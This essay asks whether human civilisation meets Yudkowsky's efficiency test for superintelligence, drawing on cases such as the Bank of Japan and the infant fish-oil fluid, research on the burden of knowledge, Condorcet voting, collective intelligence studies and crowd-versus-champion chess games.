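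Perhaps the more damaging claim is that groups are least impressive when they make large decisions. Arbital argues that Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, but that a huge company entering a Go tournament in 2010 could have done little better than send its strongest player. It thinks corporate strategy is more like Go, and that corporations are "usually strategically dumber than their smartest employee". Arbital offers no measurements, but if it is right, we would expect a civilisation to be brilliant at building things, much worse at deciding what to do, and prone to mistakes that some of its members can see.

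### Errors that nobody can predict

On Arbital, Yudkowsky sets out the efficiency test for such mistakes. One part is about beliefs and the other is about choices.

*Epistemic efficiency* concerns beliefs. A superintelligence wouldn't have to know exactly how many hydrogen atoms there are in a star. But you shouldn't be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high. If you could, the reasoning that told you so would also be available to the superintelligence, and it would already have lowered its estimate. If X is the true number and A is the agent's estimate, then

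E[X − A | everything you know] = 0

Your best guess at the agent's error is zero. The actual error may be enormous, as long as you can't predict its direction.

Share prices come close to this standard, although they are often wrong and sometimes crash. If someone says he tripled his money with a simple trick, he most likely got lucky or took a risk he hasn't noticed.

*Instrumental efficiency* concerns choices. The agent's strategy, s*, has to serve the agent's own aims, U, at least as well as anything you can come up with:

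E[U(s*)] ≥ E[U(s)] for every strategy s that you can think of

Suppose an AI's only goal is to make paperclips. Somebody predicts that it will build a factory, but you think buying existing factories would produce more paperclips. If the AI is efficient, you should expect it not to build the factory. If it builds one anyway, you should conclude that your plan had a flaw or that the factory is better than it looks, not that the AI overlooked an option you noticed.

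Both kinds of efficiency are relative to somebody. A chess program is instrumentally efficient relative to a casual player, who should assume that its apparent blunders aren't mistakes. Yudkowsky's Arbital entry doesn't say the same about a grandmaster with hours to think, although programs have improved a good deal since he wrote it. Share prices have only the epistemic kind of efficiency, because a stock market doesn't choose between strategies, and nobody knows how to pay one to design something like a nuclear power station.

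Corporations have neither kind of efficiency. A company's share price often jumps when it sacks its chief executive or abandons another policy that investors have long thought foolish. The investors couldn't correct the mistake themselves; they could only trade shares whose price already reflected it. So the share price can be efficient while the company isn't. Yudkowsky adds that if companies were instrumentally efficient, anybody could get the best power station humans can imagine by writing a good enough contract. Few companies even run internal prediction markets, where staff bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time. Arbital suggests that the results tend to embarrass overconfident managers.

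Yudkowsky concludes that corporations are not superintelligences. This doesn't quite follow, because something might be superintelligent without being efficient. A commenter on the same page offers an argument that would supply the missing step. The commenter assumes that a superintelligence is better than humans at every task, including predicting its own errors, and that it corrects any bias it knows about. It could then predict any of its errors that humans can predict, and would already have corrected them.

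The argument is valid, but it shows only that predictable mistakes rule out a superintelligence that beats humans at everything and acts on all it knows. It is fairly natural to assume that a single mind would correct the biases it knows about, but in a civilisation, thousands of people may know about a mistake for years while none of them can fix it.

### Mistakes that people know about

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is about mistakes of this kind. Its opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, calls the short-term relative pricing of large companies' shares the best estimation that modern civilisation does. Thousands of well-paid people look for errors in those prices, can trade without anybody's permission, and soon find out whether they were right. Someone who finds a systematic error of 1% can make a billion dollars by trading on it, and that trading corrects the price.

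Yudkowsky's main contrast is the Bank of Japan before 2013. Several eminent economists thought it was creating too little money and so holding back the economy. A shortage of money can reduce production because wages are slow to fall. If a firm has to sell its goods for less but pays its workers the same, it will probably lay some of them off. Yudkowsky isn't an economist, but he read economics blogs and became convinced that the policy was costing Japan trillions of dollars.

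He argued that it wasn't strange for an amateur to be right and the bank wrong. Its governors received no bonus when the economy grew. Nobody else could change the money supply. Investors who saw the mistake couldn't profit from it, because share prices already reflected the bad policy. In his *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts this reasoning and adds that even insiders who agreed with a blogger would have struggled to act.

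The bank changed course in 2013. In January it and the government announced a 2% inflation target, and in April it set out a plan to buy securities, mainly government bonds, on an unusually large scale with newly created money (*The failure to inflate Japan*, 2016). According to Yudkowsky, Japan's real output had been falling but grew by 2.3% immediately after the change.

Official figures contradict that part of the story. Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, found that Japan's real output had not been falling before 2013, except during the Great Recession. It grew by about 2% in 2013, but he saw no clear change in the trend after that. There was also no substantial, lasting inflation until 2022.

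Barnett doesn't claim that the old policy was right. Supporters of the new one reply that Japan's working-age population was shrinking, so steady growth may hide a real benefit. But correcting a mistake worth trillions of dollars should have had a clearer effect, unless the bank only half corrected it. The argument about incentives still explains how a central bank *could* persist in a serious error, but it doesn't show that Japan's did, or that the error was nearly as large as Yudkowsky thought.

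A commenter on *Inadequacy and Modesty* points out more generally that a critic's record can look better than it is. Suppose a government adopts ten of a critic's 50 proposals and eight of them work. The critic seems to be right 80% of the time, but governments usually adopt the most respectable ideas, and 30 of the other 40 might have been terrible. The efficiency test is about errors that people can predict *systematically*, so we have to count the times when outsiders were confident and wrong as well as the famous cases in which they were just as confident and right.

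### The babies and the fish oil

The book's other main case has held up better. Some babies are born unable to digest food, and doctors must feed them through a vein. The standard fluid in the United States took its fat from soybean oil, and many of the babies who received it developed liver disease and some died. A European fluid called Omegaven used fish oil instead.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander retells the history in *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story* (2021), relying mostly on a speech by Kathleen Gura, a pharmacist at Boston Children's Hospital. In 2002 Gura imported some Omegaven for a child with a soy allergy. She gave the leftovers to a colleague who was studying the liver disease in rodents, and the animals that got it stayed healthy. The team wrote nearly 20 follow-up grant proposals, but funders kept replying, "Everyone knows it's not the lipids" (lipids are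 fats). In 2004 a baby called Charlie was expected to die but recovered on Omegaven. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 2018.

Almost everyone in this story behaved reasonably. Funders believed they already knew the fat wasn't to blame. The manufacturer, Fresenius, would have had to go through an expensive approval process to sell a cheap product for a rare disease. The FDA couldn't approve a product that nobody had submitted for approval. Doctors at other hospitals would have needed special permission to import it.

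The research stalled too. In 2006 the FDA paid for a small randomised trial, in which the new fluid cut deaths by a factor of four. The trial was too small to persuade other hospitals, but it persuaded the Boston team, who then refused to run a larger one because some babies would have had to receive the old fluid. Fresenius applied in 2012, only after what Gura called a "media war".

The table compares the three cases.

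| | Share price of a large company | Japan's money supply before 2013 | Infant feeding fluid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could correct an error | Any trader | One committee | The manufacturer, then the FDA |
| What they would gain | Perhaps a billion dollars | No bonus | Probably less than applying would cost |
| When they would know they were right | Within months | After years, if ever | After a large trial that nobody would run |

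Some details that made the story famous were wrong. *The FDA Is Still Much Too Strict* (2021) quotes Alexander's first version, which said the approved fluid had too little fish oil for babies to develop properly. The problem was the liver disease, and the solution was to switch to a different fluid. Alexander also came to think better of the FDA, which had approved Gura's first import within 48 hours.

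The medical evidence is still weaker than the story suggests. A review by Cochrane, which assesses medical trials, found only the one weak study of whether the new fluid saved lives. UpToDate, a reference work for doctors, does recommend it for babies with marked and worsening liver disease who will need feeding through a vein for at least another month. Alexander's estimate of hundreds to thousands of preventable deaths among babies depends on the fluid working about as well as its users believe.

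The mistake was probably not foreseeable for the full fourteen years. In 2004 a few people in Boston suspected the soybean oil, but other specialists disagreed, and an outsider would have had no good way of knowing whom to believe. By 2013, as Alexander's *Contra Drum On The Fish Oil Story* points out, the American broadcaster NBC was reporting that an unapproved drug could save infants' lives. The error was therefore clearly foreseeable for about five years, perhaps more, which is enough to fail a test that allows no foreseeable errors.

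Yudkowsky's third, smaller example is his wife's severe winter depression. The usual light-therapy lamp hadn't helped, so he put up 130 bright bulbs at home for about $600, and she largely recovered. He couldn't find any published study of the idea. This was one patient without a control group, and he says he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably.

There is better evidence that medicine neglects trying more of a treatment. A commenter on the chapter quotes FDA researchers who found that failure to identify the best dose was a major reason for refusing to approve new drugs. Companies often settle on a dose early and seldom compare it with others in their final trials. Because this error recurs across drugs, it is much closer to a systematic mistake than anything about Japan.

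Sometimes a known mistake persists because a small group benefits from it. Suppose a tariff on sugar costs each of 300 million people $10 a year and earns each of 5,000 growers $400,000. The public loses $3 billion and the growers gain $2 billion. Few people will write to a politician about $10, while the growers can afford to hire lobbyists. The larger an organisation is, the more easily a faction can divert it in this way, because each of the other members has less reason to resist. (The growers, of course, may not regard the tariff as a mistake.)

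### How much foreseeable mistakes matter

Civilisation therefore fails the efficiency test if the test is taken literally, and it would fail even if the Japanese case were wholly wrong. The commenter on Arbital who thinks efficiency is necessary for almost nothing makes one exception, which is that it marks the point at which humans would find it hard to do anything useful. Civilisation is nowhere near that point, since a pharmacist with some leftover fluid could still improve on it. Someone replying on the same page defends efficiency as a way of telling important superintelligences from "much weaker objects like corporations", but concedes that it is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs.

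Something can also be dangerous without being efficient. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in a 2017 article for BuzzFeed that the real danger to civilisation was runaway capitalism, and that technology billionaires who feared a ruthless superintelligent AI had imagined "a devil in their own image". In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Alexander replied that a resemblance between two things can't show that one of them is harmless, just as calling the Pentagon's budget a black hole is no evidence against black holes. He added that the worry about AI started with Bostrom in Oxford and with Yudkowsky, before Silicon Valley took it up.

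Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was attacking capitalism and had used AI only as a comparison. Their reading is reasonable, although Chiang's headline did say that the real danger "isn't AI". Both dangers could be real, but the danger from AI would be harder to survive. Arbital observes that even tobacco companies are made up entirely of people who would refuse to be turned into paperclips, and that every corporation has to deal with governments and rivals whose members think as fast as its own. Neither would be true of a machine that was much faster than people and didn't need them.

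Alexander nevertheless agrees with Chiang that corporations and a future superintelligence could resemble each other, since both may pursue a goal while ignoring most of what people care about. He gives the example of Facebook, which in a sense "knows" that people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, because everyone who works there knows it. But the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

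## The argument that its knowledge is divided among specialists

Another argument against calling civilisation a superintelligence is that nobody puts together what its members know. Everyone who works at Facebook may know that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, but most knowledge isn't shared so widely. A chemist may know one half of something and a nurse the other half, and the two have never met.

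1. Civilisation holds its knowledge in separate fields.
2. Combining two pieces of knowledge requires some mind or procedure that has both.
3. Each human can hold only a few of the pieces.
4. Humans carry out every plan, and they act in familiar ways.
5. So civilisation never thinks with everything it knows.

Premise 3 rules out a human who has all the pieces, but premise 2 also allows a procedure to combine them, and civilisation has plenty of procedures, such as textbooks, conferences and markets. So the argument also needs the premise that these procedures don't combine the pieces that individuals can't, and most of the real disagreement is about whether that is true.

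The conclusion also sets a rather high standard, because people don't think with everything they know either. Someone can know that a shop closes early on Wednesdays and that it is Wednesday, and still walk there at five o'clock. Similar lapses by civilisation would count against it only if they were common or serious.

Premise 2 is close to true by definition, while the others are empirical. One could test premise 1 by measuring how often people in one field read and cite work in another, and premise 3 by measuring how long it takes to master a field and whether that time is growing. The missing premise is much harder to test, because researchers would have to count the useful conclusions that follow from existing knowledge but that nobody has drawn, and they would have to draw each conclusion before counting it.

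Supporting premise 4 would require successful predictions of what people do. But the conclusion is just as well supported without premise 4, because the premise is about action and the conclusion is about thought. The premise matters only if a superintelligence must also be able to surprise us.

### Specialists and the people who trust them

The Spanish philosopher Ortega y Gasset, in *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930), called the modern scientist a "learned ignoramus". He argued that the scientist knows "his own tiny corner of the universe" very well and little else, yet talks about politics and art as confidently as if he had studied them. Ortega wrote that by about 1890 scientists had begun to regard their ignorance of other fields as a virtue.

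Ortega y Gasset also explained why this hadn't stopped science. Much of the work in physics or biology is so mechanical that people of ordinary ability can make real discoveries by applying reliable methods to a small area. (That counts in civilisation's favour, because the system is helping ordinary people discover things.) But he thought somebody occasionally has to rebuild a science as a whole, and that this was getting too hard. Newton had done it without much philosophy, but Einstein had to absorb Kant and Mach first. Ortega expected specialised science to stall unless a new generation found a better way to unify it.

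Nearly a century later, science hasn't stalled. Chemists discovered nuclear fission in the 1930s and physicists invented the transistor in the 1940s, without a synthesis of human knowledge. His complaint about specialists' political opinions may still be fair, but he offered no evidence beyond inviting readers to look around.

The philosopher Hardwig (1985) was less troubled by specialisation. In *Epistemic Dependence*, he wrote that he believed smoking causes lung cancer, and many other things, without having evidence of his own. He could have gathered the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because "intellect is too small and life too short". He thought it was rational to believe experts, and often irrational not to.

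Scientists have to do the same. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then shared the analysis, and one spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of it. Many of the 99 wouldn't have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. All were experimenters, so none could have revised the theory if the results required it, and most theorists couldn't have run the experiment.

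Hardwig describes the general pattern with letters, but a bridge makes it easier to follow:

- A metallurgist knows how strong a batch of steel is.
- A hydrologist knows how high the river floods.
- A structural engineer takes the metallurgist's word about the steel and works out that the beams will hold.
- A designer takes the engineer's word about the beams and the hydrologist's word about the river, and works out that the bridge is safe.
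- The mayor takes the designer's word and opens the bridge.

Hardwig offers two answers to the question of who knows that the bridge is safe. Either the designer and the mayor know it without having all the evidence, or the five people know it only as a group.

Both answers weaken the argument, because the designer combined knowledge from several fields without understanding all of them. Premise 2 is still true, but "having" a piece of knowledge can mean being told one sentence by someone trustworthy. Speech conveys information slowly, but a single sentence is easy to pass on. Someone still has to realise, as the designer did, that the steel and the river both matter, and ask the right people about them. Without a designer, the metallurgist and the hydrologist could each know their part for decades without anyone drawing the conclusion.

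### Fish scales

The social psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1969 that universities leave many of those jobs unfilled. His ideal was a "fish-scale model of omniscience", in which each scholar has a narrow specialty that overlaps with others like the scales of a fish, so that together they cover everything without anyone having to be a polymath. Hodgson (2022), in *Donald T. Campbell on the institutions of scientific knowledge*, emphasises that Campbell wanted focused specialties that cross the boundaries between disciplines, rather than scholars without any boundaries.

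Campbell thought that departments prevent the overlap because they behave like tribes. Jacobs (2021) explains in *The Critique of Disciplinary Silos* that each discipline ranks its topics, and ambitious scholars choose the central ones to advance their careers. *Academography and Disciplinary Ethnocentrism*, published by CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study science and technology, quotes Campbell's description of the result, "a redundant piling up of highly similar specialties leaving interdisciplinary gaps".

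A toy example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are 100 topics in a row and 20 scholars who can each master eight neighbouring ones. If they space themselves evenly, five topics apart, they cover everything, and each scholar shares three topics with the next. Now suppose the same scholars, working just as hard, are split into four departments of five, and the members of each department space themselves only one topic apart around its centre. Each department then covers 12 topics, so the university covers 48 and nobody studies the other 52.

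Jacobs doubts that real universities look like this. Campbell never named a neglected topic, and right after drawing his diagram he said that the gaps might be only relatively neglected. If there were large unclaimed areas, ambitious scholars could make their names by moving into them, and funders could pay them to do so. Education, for example, has attracted psychologists, sociologists, anthropologists, political scientists and economists as well as schools of education.

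That is only one subject, and a popular one, so it doesn't show that gaps are rare. But it does suggest that six groups may study the same schools without reading one another. Campbell mentioned this possibility too, though his main concern was gaps. Muzafer and Carolyn Sherif, who edited the volume containing his essay, worried about inconsistency. If psychologists teach one account of how leaders and followers behave and sociologists teach a conflicting one, at least one account may be wrong. A single mind that held both would have a good chance of noticing the conflict, but two departments can keep teaching them as long as their students don't compare what they've learned.

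### The burden of knowledge

Even if scholars spaced their specialties perfectly, each scholar might cover less as knowledge grows. Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. The economist Jones (2008) replies in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* that "one must first climb up their backs", and every discovery adds to what a scholar must learn first.

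In his model, the knowledge behind a type of product, such as aeroplanes, forms a circle, with fluid mechanics at one point, materials science at another and so on. An inventor chooses a breadth, b, which is the fraction of the circle to learn. The circle has a depth, D, which increases as technology advances. The amount to learn is then

b × D

Broader knowledge gives inventors more ideas, but learning takes time and money. Suppose inventors used to learn a quarter of a circle of knowledge with a depth of 100, and the depth then doubles. They could respond in several ways.

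| | Amount each inventor learns | Share of the circle | Inventors needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25 | 25% | 4 |
| Learn twice as much | 50 | 25% | 4 |
| Learn no more | 25 | 12.5% | 8 |
| Learn a fifth more | 30 | 15% | 7 |

Jones looked for longer training, narrower expertise and larger teams in American patents from 1975 to 1999, and found all three. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Among people who got their first patent between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at that patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Each decade, inventors who worked alone became about 6% less likely to switch fields between one patent and the next. If that continued for a century, they would switch a little over half as often as at the start.

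The ages are the least certain of these figures. Patents don't include inventors' birth dates, so Jones looked the inventors up on a public website. He found a unique match for only about a quarter of them, and they weren't a random sample. But Live Science's *Older and Wiser* describes a similar pattern in his research on Nobel Prize winners and great inventors, whose age at their best-known work rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

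Teams could also have grown for other reasons, such as cheaper phone calls, but those wouldn't easily explain why patents that build on more earlier patents have larger teams and more specialised inventors. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. Yet inventors in both areas started at about the same age, and in 31 of the 36 areas that Jones compared, the average was about 29. He argues that people move between fields until each offers the same expected income, and then nobody is willing to study longer for one than for another. People in fields with more to learn therefore learn a smaller share of it and rely more on colleagues.

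So premise 3 is true and is slowly becoming truer. But the larger teams are also evidence against the missing premise, since a team combines what its members know. Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn it into a working chip. According to the history Jones quotes, probably only one person in the world did, Federico Faggin, and he joined them.

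### More researchers for the same growth

If the burden of knowledge is growing and teams don't fully make up for it, we would expect each researcher to contribute less. Wladawsky-Berger (2018), a technology blogger, quotes a working paper that Nicholas Bloom and three other economists published in its final form in 2020. They estimate that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years. Here research productivity is defined by

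economic growth rate = research productivity × research effort

If 1,000 researchers were enough to keep income per person growing at 2% a year, maintaining that growth would require 2,000 researchers after 13 years and 4,000 after 26. It would require more than 8,000 by the end of a 40-year career and about 200,000 after a century.

Measuring growth as a percentage accounts for only part of the decline in research productivity. Because 2% of a rich country's income is more than 2% of a poor country's, researchers who keep growth at 2% add more every year. At that rate, income doubles about every 35 years. If we count the absolute amount added per researcher instead, productivity still halves about every 21 years.

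The reason productivity fell is less clear. People may have made the easy discoveries first, leaving the harder ones. Jones notes that this "fishing-out" effect and the burden of knowledge would slow growth in much the same way, so we can't tell them apart from the decline alone. If the burden is to blame, a mind that could learn every field would do much better than specialists, but if the easy discoveries are gone, it would face the same hard ones that they do. The estimate predates AI systems that do research, so the trend may have changed since.

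### Cooperation without an overview

In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Polanyi (1962) argues that scientists combine their knowledge although none of them sees the whole. He compares them to people doing a huge jigsaw puzzle. If everybody takes an equal share of the pieces home, hardly any fit together. If everybody gets a complete copy of the puzzle, the group does little better than its best member. But if they all work at one table, each can see what the others have placed and look for the next piece that fits. Scientists do this by reading each other's results. Polanyi regards Hayek's market, in which people respond to prices, as a special case of this kind of coordination.

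In support, he imagines every scientist losing contact with all the others. People shelling peas would shell just as many in separate rooms, but scientists would work for a while on the problems they already had, then run out of good ones, and science would stop. This is a good argument against the idea that fields are sealed off from each other, but it doesn't show how often scientists overlook chances to build on each other's work.

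Polanyi admits that no scientist understands more than a tiny fraction of science. But each can judge some work in neighbouring fields, whose members can judge the fields next to theirs, and so on from astronomy to medicine. These chains keep standards roughly equal, so an astronomer can reasonably trust a medical result. Polanyi therefore calls scientific opinion "an opinion not held by any single human mind". This closely resembles Campbell's picture of fish scales, except that Polanyi thought the specialties already overlapped.

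But the chains carry trust much better than ideas. An astronomer may have good reason to trust medical journals and still not know that one of them contains a method that would solve her problem. The chains can also block ideas. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh reported that hydrogen atoms hitting a wire released an astonishing amount of energy, and physicists ignored him, although the ones Polanyi asked couldn't find a fault in the experiment. Polanyi thinks they missed nothing, but he accepts that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses good work.

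The philosopher Kitcher (1990) defends division for another reason in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*. He begins with the theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Almost every chemist in Europe favoured this theory in the 1770s, but by 1804 chemists had abandoned it. A community can change its mind like that only if some people work on the less popular theory before the evidence favours it.

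*Research Motivations and "The Division of Cognitive Labor"* summarises Philip Kitcher's surprising suggestion that scientists who want credit may divide the work better than scientists who want only the truth. Suppose 100 scientists can attack a problem by method A, which has a 70% chance of working, or method B, which has a 30% chance. These chances don't depend on how many people use each method. If everyone picks A because it is more likely to work, there is a 30% chance that nobody solves the problem. But suppose each method, if it works, earns a prize that its users share equally. While everyone uses A, each scientist can expect 0.7% of a prize, and the first to switch to B can expect 30%. People keep switching until 70 use A and 30 use B, when everyone can expect 1%. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that nobody solves the problem is then 21%.

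But this is a different kind of division from the one in the argument. As *The epistemic significance of diversity* (2019) explains, Kitcher's diversity consists of different theories or methods for the same problem. Only one of them has to succeed, and everybody can then adopt it. By contrast, when a problem needs both a metallurgist and a hydrologist, nobody gets the answer until both have contributed.

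A forum commenter gives a better example for that case, in reply to the claim that extra people add only parallel speed. Together, a geologist, a geophysicist and a petroleum engineer have a good chance of finding and producing oil, but that chance falls sharply if any of them leaves. Suppose each has an 80% chance of getting their own part right and a 5% chance of getting anyone else's right. All three parts have to be right for the well to produce.

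| | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| All three together | 51% |
| Any two of them | 3.2% |
| One alone | 0.2% |
| Three separate attempts, one each | 0.6% |

The same three people are about 85 times as likely to succeed working together as working separately. The commenter adds that too many engineers on one project get in each other's way, but the team does well because its members know different things. They don't need to teach each other their subjects, since the geologist can tell the engineer in one sentence where to drill.

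### Division and failure to recombine

Oil companies have drilled enough wells to know which specialists to hire. Combining knowledge is much harder when nobody suspects that two fields have anything to offer each other, and there are too many combinations to check them all. Jacobs puts the number of peer-reviewed journals at about 28,000. That makes roughly 392 million pairs, and a reader who compared one pair a day would need more than a million years to get through them.

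Most of those comparisons would also be a waste of time because, as Jacobs points out, some ideas are too far apart to be useful to each other. A superintelligence would probably skip them too. It might well have specialised parts, as a human brain does, and the part of a brain that recognises faces doesn't need to understand arithmetic. So the division of civilisation's knowledge among specialists is a strong objection only if there are pieces that fit together and would produce something worth having, but that nobody combines.

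There are good reasons to expect this to happen sometimes. Russell (2022), in *Three Problems of Interdisciplinarity*, points out that mastering even one discipline takes years, that experts in different disciplines often misunderstand each other, and that one side often gains nothing from working together. For instance, a biologist may need a statistician for work that is too routine to interest one. The microprocessor team overcame these obstacles, but we know about Faggin because somebody found him. To learn how often nobody finds the right person, researchers have to search the published literature for findings that fit together but that no one has yet combined.

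## Whether many minds outperform the best single mind

A group can do better than one person even if its members never combine what they know, simply because more people are trying. Suppose a puzzle has an answer that anybody can recognise as right, and each person working alone has probability p of finding it. A group of n people fails only if all of them fail, so its chance of success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

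If each person independently has a 10% chance of finding the answer to a problem, the chance that at least one person finds it is 65% in a group of ten and 99.5% in a group of 50. If each person's chance is one in a million, humanity would still almost certainly find the answer, since about 8,000 of the world's eight billion people would be expected to find it. But if everyone's chance is zero, eight billion people do no better than one.

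The formula also assumes that the group adopts the right answer as soon as somebody has it. That's reasonable for a crossword clue, where everyone can see that the word fits. It didn't hold for the infant feeding fluid, because specialists elsewhere had no quick way to check the Boston team's answer. If 101 people each have a 10% chance of being right, somebody is almost certainly right, but about 90 of them are wrong, so the group will be wrong if it decides by majority.

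### When voting helps

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when a majority vote is more reliable than a single voter. Suppose n people answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability p, and n is odd. The chance that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n.

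If 101 voters are each right 60% of the time, an average of about 61 are right on each question, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. The majority is wrong only if fewer than 51 voters are right, which is roughly two standard deviations below average, so the majority is right 98% of the time. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 2% of the time.

The voters must also make their mistakes independently. Suppose some of the 101 copy an adviser who, like everyone else, is right 60% of the time.

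| Voters who copy the adviser | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 20 | 73% |
| 40 | 60% |

With 40 copiers, the adviser in effect decides every vote. When the adviser is wrong, at least 51 of the other 61 voters must be right to outvote the copiers, which almost never happens. The group is therefore about as good as its adviser, so it does badly with an ordinary one but rather well with a grandmaster.

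Other tasks turn individual efforts into a result in other ways, and some of them get worse with numbers.

| Task | One person | 101 people |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a puzzle whose answer anyone can recognise (10% chance each) | 10% | Almost 100% |
| Vote on a yes-or-no question (each right 60% of the time) | 60% | 98% |
| Vote on a yes-or-no question (each right 40% of the time) | 40% | 2% |
| Guess an ox's weight and take the average (guesses typically 100 kg out) | 100 kg out | About 10 kg out |
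| Complete a procedure with one step per person (each 99% reliable) | 99% | 36% |

The average gets better because guesses that are too high cancel out guesses that are too low. If everybody guesses 20 kg too low for the same reason, the average stays 20 kg too low however many people guess. The procedure in the last row gets worse because one slip ruins it. Civilisation depends on very long procedures, and people manage them by checking each other's work. If a second person catches nine slips out of ten, the 101-step procedure works 90% of the time instead of 36%.

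### Puzzles and group IQ

In 1932 the American psychologist Marjorie Shaw compared students working alone with students working in groups of four. In one of her puzzles, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The 21 students who worked alone made 63 attempts at three such puzzles, and five of the attempts succeeded. Five groups made 15 attempts, and eight succeeded.

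Since one student had about an 8% chance of success, the formula gives about a 28% chance that at least one of four independent students succeeds, which is also the chance that the best of the four succeeds alone. Shaw's groups succeeded 53% of the time, so they seem to have done better than their best members would have alone. Shaw thought this was because members caught one another's mistakes. The evidence is thin, however, because there were only five groups, and one or two unusually able ones could have produced much of the difference.

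Missionary puzzles are also only one kind of task, and a superintelligence has to do well at nearly every kind. In 2010, Anita Woolley and four colleagues asked whether groups have a general ability, as individuals seem to. They had 699 people, in groups of two to five, solve visual puzzles, brainstorm, make moral judgements together and negotiate over limited resources. They then looked for a single factor that would explain why some groups did well on most of the tasks.

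According to *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, a later study of the same kind, the first factor explained 43% of the variation in the groups' scores. In tests of individuals it usually explains 30–50%. To see what 43% means, suppose there are k tasks and the scores on any two of them have the same correlation, r. The first factor then explains

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

of the variation. With five unrelated tasks that comes to 20%, and with five tasks correlated at 0.29 it comes to 43%. So a group that was good at one task tended to be good at the others, but there were plenty of exceptions.

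The intelligence of a group's cleverest member was only weakly related to the factor. Groups scored higher if they included more women and if their members took turns in conversation and were good at reading other people's feelings.

Christoph Riedl, Woolley and their co-authors pooled 22 studies covering 1,356 groups in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021). They found strong support for the collective intelligence factor. The way a group worked together predicted it best, about twice as well as the members' individual skill. Groups with more women also performed better, apparently because women scored higher on social perceptiveness.

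Other psychologists doubt that the factor exists. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed data from several of the studies and concluded that no general factor explained much of the variation across a wide range of group tasks. Their simulations suggested that some of what looked like a property of the group could come from its individual members. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, defended the factor against their criticism.

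Replications had not settled the matter by the end of 2019. Teams that included Woolley or her collaborators had reproduced the factor each time, while independent teams had reproduced it only partly or not at all. Most of the experiments were also too small to detect a moderate effect reliably.

The explanations proposed for the factor are no better supported. *High-performing teams* tested turn-taking, social perceptiveness and the share of women, and found no significant link between any of them and group performance. Groups with more conscientious members performed moderately better. The article also cites earlier meta-analyses in which members' average intelligence correlated at 0.31 with group performance, which explains about a tenth of the variation.

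Part of the disagreement may be about tasks. Groups have shown a general ability across well-structured tasks, such as puzzles with a definite answer, but not across ill-structured ones. In *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, Barlow concludes from experiments with online groups that the task and the way members communicate matter more than the members' intelligence. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) re-examined the 22 studies and found that a model with three lower-level factors fitted well. They interpret these factors as collective memory, attention and reasoning.

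The existence of the factor has limited bearing on the question about civilisation, because the factor ranks groups only against other groups. Every group in a study could share a general ability and still do worse than its best member. The groups were also tiny, often consisted of strangers and usually had only an hour or two together. Organisation probably matters a great deal for civilisation too, since even the sceptics think that the way a group communicates affects how well it does.

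### The world plays chess

Far larger groups have played strong individuals at chess. In each of the four games below, one player faced a crowd that anyone could join, and the crowd chose its moves by vote. The crowd lost three games and drew one.

| | Kasparov, 1999 | Anand, 2024 | Carlsen, 2025 | Rozman, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Over 50,000 | 68,969 | Over 143,000 | 225,054 |
| Result for the crowd | Lost in 62 moves | Lost in 24 | Drew in 32 | Lost in 41 |
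| Advisers | Four teenage analysts | Four coaches | Five coaches | Two coaches |
| Chess programs | The crowd used them | Barred | Barred | Barred |

The first three opponents were each world champion at some point, and Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen each had the highest rating in the world at the time of their games. Levy Rozman, a popular chess teacher known as GothamChess, is an International Master, one rank below grandmaster.

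In the Carlsen game, voters had 24 hours for each move, and the move with the most votes was played even if most people had voted for something else. The coaches posted their analysis in the comments under the board but had no power over the result. The three recent games were hosted on Chess.com, whose general rules, *How do I play Vote Chess?*, ban chess programs and outside help. Players may look up openings in a database, but that was little use against Carlsen because the game began with the back-row pieces in a partly random order.

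Far fewer people took part in each move than the headline figure of 143,000 suggests. *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, by the Chess.com reporter TarjeiJS, gives a total of 508,000 votes, an average of about 16,000 per move and fewer than four per player.

The draw was still a better result for the crowd than the organisers expected. In *Announcing*, its notice of the match, Chess.com had answered "Yes, almost definitely" to whether Carlsen would beat the entire world. Craig Clawitter, an American chess master who played for the crowd, told Michigan Public (*Team World manages a draw in marathon chess showdown*, 2025) that he wasn't really surprised, because ordinary players have become so much better.

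One draw proves rather little, though. Under the Elo system, which chess uses for its ratings, a side rated d points below its opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points a game, with half a point for a draw. For a side 200 points weaker that comes to 0.24, which it could achieve by drawing nearly half its games and losing the rest. So the crowd may have been much weaker than Carlsen and had a good day.

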